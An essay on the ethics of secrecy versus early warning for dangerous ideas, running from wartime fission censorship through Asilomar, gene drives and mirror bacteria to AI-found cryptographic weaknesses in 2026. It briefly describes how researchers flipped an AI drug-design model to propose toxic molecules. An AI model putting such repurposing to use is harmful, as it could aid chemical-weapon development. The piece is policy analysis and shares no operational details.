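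Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement. Unlike Szilard a year earlier, Breit represented an established scientific body and needed the agreement of only one country's scientists. The war had also changed people's minds. As German troops were overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a system six months earlier.

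### Flerov's inference from silence

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet nuclear physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, followed foreign research on uranium in his spare time. Articles on the subject had appeared regularly before the war, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he found that they had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had made the research secret and were working on a bomb.

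In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work (quoted in *Georgy Flerov*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

Silence is strong evidence of a secret programme when people would otherwise have published. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that such a programme exists, and that articles would stop with 90% probability if it does and 10% if it doesn't. If the articles stop, the probability of a secret programme rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. A steady supply of harmless papers would have weakened the inference. This resembles Bostrom's signalling hazard, and readers of the US government's 2026 warning about cryptography could reason similarly.

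Flerov was right, but his letter may have changed little. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) write in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Soviet physics institute where Flerov worked, that the fate of his original letters to the government is still unclear. One letter did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's official for science.

Soviet spies had better evidence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. The government did not act at first because the German army was approaching the capital and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. After more intelligence arrived, including news of German research, Stalin ordered a study in September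 1942. He made the project a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books also finds it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference.

### What the censorship protected

The best evidence that the censorship helped is Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they tried to use heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

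That is possible, but Germany's programme had other problems. Its physicists were divided, and when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Historians still disagree about whether he misunderstood the task or was not eager to build a bomb.

Withholding the carbon figure also misled people on the Allied side. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were already committed to heavy water, and the British adopted their view that carbon was an unlikely choice. According to Weart, Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first either, though Dyakov and Gurevich credit the physicist Igor Kurchatov with suggesting it in 1940.

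The theory of the bomb was much harder to keep secret. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate how much material a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. The next year he and Otto Frisch built on it in the secret memorandum that started the British project. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper to work out how much uranium a bomb would require. They belonged to a strong physics community that could have built a bomb without espionage, though Holloway thinks it would have taken longer.

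The physicists therefore had more success hiding particular results than hiding the idea of a bomb. A competent team can come up with the same idea independently, but measuring a number may require special equipment and a careful experiment, and the team can still get it wrong. By the end of the war, Szilard himself was among the scientists who warned policymakers that they could not keep the ideas behind the Manhattan Project secret, as CERN Courier recounts.

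### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project also faced a frightening hypothesis that would have been useless to an enemy. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or oceans that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting and later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person.

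Hans Bethe soon found weaknesses in Teller's calculation and concluded that such a reaction would not spread. Physicists at Los Alamos continued to check the question. They had to rely on calculation because an experiment could set off the reaction they feared.

Suppressing the hypothesis would have protected nobody, because no government could have used it to conquer its neighbours, and the people about to test a bomb most needed to hear it. A filter that blocked every alarming idea about nuclear explosions would have blocked this one.

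Secrecy still made the question harder to check, since only scientists inside the project could examine the calculations before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out their analysis in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946. They found that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, even on pessimistic assumptions. But they recommended further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

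The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later denied that the scientists had accepted such odds and said the reaction was impossible. Whichever account is right, a few people made a decision on behalf of everyone on Earth, and almost nobody outside the project knew that the possibility had been considered.

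### Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline"

In 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked publications to voluntarily avoid discussing atomic energy. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent sent to destroy a uranium bomb on another planet. The story alarmed officials, who feared that someone had leaked information from the Manhattan Project.

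Military investigators questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell. Campbell, who had studied physics, had suggested the subject to Cartmill and sent him technical background. The material came from open publications, which any German physicist could have read, and the investigators found no leak.

Campbell later said that he had persuaded officials not to pull the magazine from sale, because doing so would have shown that the subject mattered. Suppression would have drawn attention, as it did with *Spycatcher*, and could have given away more than the story did.

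A quiet investigation was still reasonable, because a leaked secret and an independent rediscovery can look identical on the page. To tell them apart, the investigators had to find out where the information came from, and they could ask Campbell and check his answer. With an AI system, it may be much harder to establish whether an idea came from a document in the training data or the system put it together from harmless parts.

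### United States v. Progressive

The dispute over open sources continued after the war. Early in 1946, a group of physicists submitted a book on nuclear fission to McGraw-Hill. They argued that any physicist in any country could have worked out its contents from the government's published account of the bomb project and recent scientific literature. They still ran into trouble over secrecy, and the law was unclear at the time.

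Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. The 1954 Act's definition covers "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they require, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that information is secret, and it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted data has neither limit. On the government's reading, known as the "born secret" doctrine, a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home has created a secret, even without seeing a classified document.

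The Act restricts sharing the idea but does not make it a crime to have it. In particular, it punishes people who pass on restricted data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that sharing it will have either effect. The government can also ask a court to stop someone from sharing the data.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had pieced it together from published material, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. He wanted to show that official secrecy prevented public debate. When the editors asked the Department of Energy to comment on the article's accuracy, officials asked them to remove parts of it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

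On 26 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, while a mistaken ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. Szilard had reasoned similarly in 1939, when he argued for precautions against something Fermi thought had a one-in-ten chance of being possible.

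The government's case soon began to weaken. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports containing similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The lawsuit also suggested that Morland's account was broadly correct, because the government would have had little reason to suppress a mistaken one.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, announced a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, which the first entry classified by the government would win. He also wrote a long letter to a senator about how the weapon worked and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed the letter, and the next day the government announced it was dropping the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

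The injunction had delayed the article by about six months and drawn far more attention to it than a small magazine could normally attract. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. Because the government dropped the suit, the appeals court never decided whether the "born secret" doctrine was constitutional.

It is unsettled how the doctrine would apply to an idea that a machine produces. Read literally, the Act covers data from any source, so an AI system could create restricted data on a company's server before any person had seen them. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified information about a uranium enrichment method even though a private Australian company had developed it.

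But an AI system's untested hypothesis might be wrong, and it is unclear whether a wrong guess counts as "data". Officials could hardly tell a developer which guesses were secret without revealing which ones were right. It is also hard to say who would be responsible for sharing the idea, because the developer might not know that it existed and the user might not understand its significance. A developer who asked the government for advice could be sued, as *The Progressive* was after its editors asked for comments.

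Even the broadest reading of the doctrine covers only nuclear information. American law has no equivalent for biology or cryptography. If a private company's AI system produces a dangerous hypothesis in one of those fields, the hypothesis is not automatically secret, though export controls or a secrecy order on a patent application may still restrict it.

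## Announcing a danger early: cases from biology and chemistry

Szilard tried to keep a dangerous idea quiet before anyone could act on it, but biologists have sometimes announced one instead. They hoped laboratories would accept limits more readily while few careers or products depended on the work. But an announcement also reaches people who might want to use the idea to cause harm, and nobody can take it back.

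### Asilomar and the pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and called Berg to object. He feared that bacteria carrying foreign DNA might escape and make people ill. Nobody had evidence that this would happen, but Berg could not rule it out, so he put off the experiment.

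Two years later Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues found an easier way to join DNA from different organisms, one that many laboratories could use. Scientists who heard about it at a conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's biomedical research, to consider guidelines. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

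Laboratories appear to have kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed formal restrictions. Most of the others agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the work was safer than many had feared.

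Berg had several advantages over Szilard. Szilard needed physicists to hide results they already had, and he could not explain why in public. Berg could publish his reasons, and his colleagues could see that others who wanted to do the experiments were also giving them up. No war was approaching, and the main American funder could make its grants conditional on the rules.

Most of the people who made the decisions at Asilomar were scientists with a stake in the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and temporarily halted some of the work. The Asilomar organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a programme to apply the new genetics to weapons, which no voluntary pause could have stopped.

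### Wein and Liu's food attack paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and the graduate student Yifan Liu wrote a paper modelling a hypothetical terrorist attack on the American food supply. They also proposed safeguards, such as requiring testing and making the government's voluntary guidelines mandatory.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005. Check (2005) reports in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal delayed it because the US health department raised concerns. Stewart Simonson, the department's official for public health emergencies, wrote to Bruce Alberts, the academy's president. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005), Simonson warned that the research was a "roadmap for terrorists".

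After several weeks of discussion, the academy decided to publish the paper. It came out on 28 June "as originally accepted", according to Alberts, whom McCook quotes in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*.

Journals had little experience with such disputes. In 2003, many had promised a special review for papers with possible security risks, and PNAS had given this paper one. But Campbell records in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals* that PNAS had never before delayed, changed or refused a paper on these grounds. The American Society for Microbiology had checked more than 500 manuscripts on closely regulated agents and withheld none.

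Alberts defended the decision in an editorial, arguing that terrorists could already find the information online and that open publication lets other scientists correct and improve an analysis. He also argued that showing the results only to a small circle of officials would leave many people who could use them uninformed. Wein added that publication lets the public pressure policymakers who are slow to act. The health department's spokesman, Marc Wolfson, replied that his department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

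By the time the paper appeared, delaying it could no longer keep the idea secret, because Wein had described the scenario in *The New York Times* in May. The dispute then spread the idea further. Clay Detlefsen, who represented the food companies concerned, wrote in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* that the story eventually ran in more than 500 newspapers. He thought it was too easy to say that terrorists already knew everything in the paper, because disturbed people with no interest in scientific journals might copy an attack they had seen on the news.

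Detlefsen also said the paper was wrong. Government scientists had studied a similar scenario in the 1950s, and both their work and more recent research suggested that normal processing gave much better protection than Wein had assumed. Neither study was public, so Wein could not have used them, which supports Alberts's case for openness.

Detlefsen had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons researcher at the University of Maryland, was also sceptical. He argued that Wein had made the attack look much easier than it would be, and that "gross exaggeration" of bioterrorism had influenced American policy.

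No such attack has followed. It is hard to tell whether the paper made the food supply safer. Companies tightened security, but according to Detlefsen they were acting on a government analysis completed soon after the attacks of September 2001. The Food and Drug Administration had raised this scenario with them in 2002, three years before Wein published it.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a method of spreading an engineered genetic change through a wild population. Biologists had discussed the idea for years, and by 2014 new gene-editing tools had made it look practical. Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, and his colleagues decided to publicly describe a version based on those tools before they had built one.

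In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) recalls that he and his colleagues consulted experts from a variety of fields before going to a journal, and the experts agreed that gene drives would be difficult to misuse. A gene drive spreads slowly, over generations. Genetic sequencing can easily detect it, and scientists can overwrite it by releasing another.

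The team also had an ethical reason to publish. A gene drive alters ecosystems that many people share, so Esvelt thought those people should have a say before scientists finished the work. He hoped that openness would prevent accidental releases and earn public trust. It would also test a new practice, announcing research plans before doing the experiments. He chose gene drives for this test partly because he considered the field relatively low-risk.

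Staying silent would probably have gained little time, because Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, independently developed a similar system in fruit flies and published it in March 2015. Later that year, within months of the first experiments, Bier joined scientists from rival groups, including Esvelt's colleague George Church, in publishing laboratory safeguards.

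The 2014 proposal had mentioned conservation as a possible use of gene drive. In 2017 Esvelt and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, warned that the basic form was too likely to spread beyond its target for that use, and Esvelt called his earlier suggestion a mistake. The safety experts had been asked about misuse, but the greater worry turned out to be well-meaning people drawn to a use like conservation.

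### Mirror bacteria

Gene drives looked suitable for open discussion because scientists could detect and reverse them, but the spread of mirror bacteria might be impossible to reverse. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. Nobody has made a bacterium from the opposite forms, but one might spread widely because immune systems, predators and antibiotics could not stop it.

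*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) dates the first warnings about mirror life to 1992. The warnings did not prevent governments from funding the idea. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

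*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, recounts how some of the scientists who had worked towards mirror life later decided against it and helped write a new warning. The warning appeared in *Science* in December 2024, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists were behind it. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that it was safe. They wanted to see continued research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful medicines, and continued efforts to build ordinary cells from scratch.

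The group published a detailed technical report at the same time, covering both how feasible mirror bacteria were and how dangerous. The report concluded that nobody could make them with existing technology, and that overcoming the obstacles would take a great deal of money and time. Ireland gives experts' estimates of another 10 to 30 years. The details were therefore of little immediate help to anyone who wanted to make the bacteria, and other scientists needed them to judge whether the alarm was justified.

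The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings on mirror life. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which some of the authors organise discussions, asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and how to govern it. In March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing. It warned that further progress could lower the cost and allow a wider range of people to try.

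In July, the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends starting early on measures that take years, such as legislation and treaties, and not relying heavily on countermeasures. On the same day, RAND published guidance titled *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

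Scientists give up very little now by agreeing not to build mirror bacteria, as no group is known to be trying. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research on mirror molecules and research on synthetic cells might together make a mirror cell possible, even if neither group of scientists intended it. Restricting either field would slow work that could lead to new drugs, so researchers there already have a lot to lose, even though the final step is decades away.

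The warning has also prompted work on defence. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers at Strathclyde and Durham universities have proposed a way to detect mirror organisms from the light given off by a treated sample. They have not tested it yet, but they can begin with ordinary cells, without creating mirror organisms.

It is too early to say that the warning worked. The scientists who issued it already believed in 2024 that nobody was actively pursuing mirror bacteria, so the absence of such projects in 2026 is weak evidence. Better evidence is that several of these scientists had wanted to create mirror life and changed their minds when they examined the risks, which suggests that the argument can persuade the people most likely to do the work.

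### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In those cases people thought of the danger themselves, but in an early automated case a computer program supplied the candidates. In 2020 the organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to discuss how others might misuse its technology. According to *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* in Scientific American, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, soon thought of an experiment.

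The company had a program that proposed new molecules as possible medicines and penalized any it predicted to be toxic. Urbina and Ekins changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set, including known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. The program predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than known weapons.

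Urbina and Ekins published a commentary in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against such weapons. They reported the reversal, the number of molecules, the time it took and a general account of the method. They withheld the list of new molecules and the details needed to repeat the work, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* quotes an account that describes the results as "under lock and key".

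In Bostrom's terms, the researchers withheld the data hazard (the molecules) but published the idea hazard (the idea of generating them). They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. The idea can be stated in one sentence, and other specialists could probably have thought of it. But the researchers had spent decades in the field without considering it, which suggests that a simple idea may not be obvious.

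Turning a list of candidates into a weapon would take much more work. The toxicity scores were only predictions, and they were less reliable because the new molecules differed markedly from those used to build the toxicity model. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. An attacker would have to find a real poison among thousands of candidates, then produce and use it without poisoning themselves.

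Drug developers face a similar gap. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a new molecule proposed by AI can still need a decade of clinical testing. A poison does not have to pass clinical trials, so the comparison overstates how long an attacker would need.

The list included known weapons, which is evidence that the program had learned something real about toxicity. This also weakens the case for alarm, because an attacker who wants a chemical weapon can start with one known to work. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing new agents unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". New molecules would matter most to an attacker who could already make them and needed something that existing defences would miss.

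*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who want to raise a concern to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard. Urbina and Ekins went no further than running a computer program, which fits the advice. They could have stopped earlier and only argued that the reversal would work, but a numerical result was much harder for their colleagues to dismiss.

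In a follow-up letter, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) called the episode *A teachable moment for dual-use*. They had already recommended training for scientists, a hotline for reporting misuse and tighter control over who can use such models. Practice in biology has been slow to change. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards.

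### When a warning helps the wrong people

Supporters of early warning argue that norms form most easily before scientists have built careers on a technique, when they lose little by agreeing to limits. Asilomar, the gene drive safeguards and researchers' decision to give up on mirror life support this. The objection is that a warning may also inform people who would misuse the technique and have no reason to honour the norm.

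Esvelt makes this objection even though he had announced gene drives himself. His example is a team that assembled a virus from scratch. The work physically harmed nobody, and specialists already knew this was possible, but news reports spelled out the implications for everyone else, creating an attention hazard. His paper mentions other dangerous material that is freely available but gives no references to it, because each new citation makes it a little easier to find.

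Esvelt's main complaint is that experts discuss safety only after the information is public, because scientists usually keep their plans secret until they publish, for fear that a rival will do so first. If others had known about the virus project in advance, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits. He proposes that scientists register their plans publicly in fields like gene drives, and submit them for confidential review in fields where the plan itself may be dangerous. He thinks some ideas may be too hazardous to share publicly in any form.

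Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that both openness and secrecy can backfire. For example, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

In 2013, researchers reported a new form of a toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. Because they knew of no treatment, they withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but it also meant fewer laboratories could develop a treatment or check the claim. Other laboratories later obtained samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers had acted responsibly given what they believed, but withholding the sequence made their error harder to discover.

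Lewis and colleagues suggest asking who would misuse the information. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated organisations, they can probably work out an easy idea for themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never come up with even an easy idea alone. Mirror bacteria were a better subject for a public warning by this test than an attack on the food supply, since only a large and expert team could hope to make them.

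Whether a public warning reduces the danger also depends on whether the harm is more likely to come from accident or malice. Suppose there is a 4% chance that well-meaning scientists will create some hazard because they don't recognise it, and a 0.5% chance that someone will create it on purpose. If a warning cuts the accidental risk to 1% and doubles the deliberate risk to 1%, the total falls from about 4.5% to about 2%. If the starting figures were reversed, the same proportional changes would raise the total from about 4.5% to just over 8%.

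These numbers are invented, but they help explain why the cases differ. Berg wrote to colleagues who might have caused an accident, and so did the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria. They had good reason to expect their colleagues to listen. Wein described a crime, and no appeal to scientists could make a terrorist less likely to commit it. His case for publishing depended on whether officials and companies would strengthen their defences faster than an attacker could act.

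The balance can also change after publication. Lewis and colleagues advise judging information by how dangerous it is likely to become, because falling costs can let more people act on an old idea. An announcement about mirror bacteria that helps nobody do harm today will still be available in 20 years. Publishing it now is a bet that governments and scientists will use that time better than anyone hostile will.

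### Cases in which no harm followed

Nobody has traced a disaster to any of these announcements. That is reassuring, but five cases are too few to show that early warning is safe. If each announcement had a 20% chance of leading to serious harm, all five would be harmless about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With a 45% chance, all five would be harmless about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the cases are alike and that enough time has passed for harm to appear, but it plainly has not for mirror bacteria.

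If no harm follows a warning, the danger may never have existed, the precautions may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause harm. Asilomar is the easiest case to interpret because scientists went on to do the experiments in large numbers, under rules that grew looser, and the feared outbreaks did not occur. Most of the original fear was therefore probably excessive, though the early precautions may have prevented some accidents. Scientists cannot safely test the fears about mirror bacteria in the same way.

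The cases are more informative about how people behave after a warning. Laboratories observed a voluntary pause in 1974 without knowing whether the risk was real. Rival gene drive teams agreed on safeguards, and a government request to delay a paper brought it worldwide publicity. Historians can document these responses whether or not anyone was hurt, but they cannot determine how many would-be attackers read about an idea and gave up, or are still working on it.

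The record also leaves out researchers who decided to say nothing. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, some of them may have prevented a catastrophe, and others may have destroyed evidence that doctors will need.

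## Warning without details: the cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026

When scientists warned about mirror bacteria, they published a detailed technical report so that others could check their reasoning. In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies warned that researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, but they did not publish the evidence. They urged organisations to switch to newer systems. By 7 December they had not named a vulnerable method or explained how anyone might exploit it.

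Cryptography keeps information private with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a method published in 1978, probably owes its security to the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take longer than anyone could wait. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, as the computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). People trust RSA because many attempts to find a fast factoring method have failed, but nobody has published a proof that none exists. An attacker with such a method would need no rare materials, so the main protection is that nobody has thought of one.

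Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer alternative, does a similar job with smaller keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the United States, ran an open process to choose replacements. It published the first of these post-quantum standards in 2024. Switching takes years, partly because some equipment is hard or impossible to update after purchase. Spies can record encrypted messages now, so a weakness that somebody learns to exploit in ten years could expose a message sent today.

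### From private reports to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and that nothing leaked for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They reported this to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets.

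On 2 December the government published two documents that differed in tone. In the first, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In the second, a press release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat". Neither document named a company, a discovery or an algorithm, as Robinson (2026) notes in *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*.

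Along with its press release, the NSA published seven pages of guidance for people who run or supply classified and military systems. It told them to list every place they use cryptography, start with the quickest and broadest fixes, isolate equipment they cannot upgrade, and find and remove several common cryptographic methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems.

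Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice that night. The next day NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their plans and promised earlier dates for retiring the older methods. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery about cryptography in current use but saw "no immediate threat".

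In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them may mean replacing the cryptographic method altogether rather than patching a program. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and that the public faced no immediate threat.

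They said they had reported the findings promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

### An attack or a promising direction?

VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it. This can be consistent with their statement that they had found weaknesses, because cryptographers call a method broken long before anyone can use the flaw to read a message. According to Soghoian (2026), *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave a similar caution when he passed on a rumour about the findings.

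Suppose the designers of a cipher claim that breaking it takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If somebody finds a shortcut that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the designers' claim is false and cryptographers may call the cipher broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. If a second shortcut reduces the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would finish in two weeks. These figures are invented and don't describe the real findings. Researchers might treat a weakness as urgent even when it is impractical to exploit, because the next improvement could make it practical.

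VandeHei's short account does not name its sources or make clear what the companies would have spent the computing power on. They might already have had a complete method that was too expensive to run. Or they might have had a promising line of research that they expected their models to turn into an attack with more work, in which case they were guarding something close to a hypothesis. In their joint statement, the companies said they had found weaknesses, not that they suspected some, which suggests that at least part of what they had was an established result.

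The government's response is better evidence that an unfinished idea was part of the danger. Officials asked the companies to pause the research, which would have been unnecessary if securing a finished attack were enough. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and build on it. The companies also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, which would not help anyone break a code but might help a rival estimate how much effort the search takes.

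In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard, though an unusually well-supported one. Someone who stole these findings would know where to look and that the search had already produced something, without having to work out which ideas were worth pursuing, as they would with a list of speculative proposals. The remaining work would take mathematical skill, good AI models and perhaps a great deal of computing power, so a few governments and companies could do it, but an ordinary criminal could not.

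Rivals also learned from the warning that AI models can help find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, and that two companies had separately used them to do so. The government could hardly explain the hurry without revealing this.

### The lattice papers Anthropic published

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published full details of other AI-generated results about cryptography. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on problems about structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them more efficient than unstructured lattices but may also make them easier to attack.

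Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and also showed them to the US government. The cryptographers' verdict, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out with the papers on 30 November. The most prominent result is a new method for attacking certain structured-lattice problems with a quantum computer. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so the work grows much more slowly as the problem gets larger than it would for an exponential method.

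A method whose running time grows more slowly can still be slower at the sizes people use. Suppose one method takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n^(20 × log₂ n), where n measures the size of the problem. If n is 256, the first takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so the second is far slower. If n is 65,536, the first takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps and the second only 2⁵¹²⁰. The 20 is arbitrary, but n is 256 in the two NIST standards the panel examined. Their designers increase security by adding more components of that size rather than making each one larger.

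The panel used AI models to help make the new attack as efficient as possible, then estimated how much computation it would need against these standards. It found that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

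Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and other results in the papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel advised organisations to continue switching to the post-quantum standards. It also expected someone to improve the attack soon, and urged NIST to standardise a wider range of alternatives in case one family fails. The following day, the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, in which Ryan (2026) agreed that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

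Because Anthropic published the papers, anyone with the expertise could check the claims and see that there was no emergency. Only a small group could check the withheld findings. Withholding them may still have been right. The lattice attack was safe to publish because nobody can run it, but the withheld findings may be much closer to practical use.

The panel also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. That would help defenders choose a replacement. But when findings are withheld, a list of the systems that resisted attack would help an attacker work out which ones had not.

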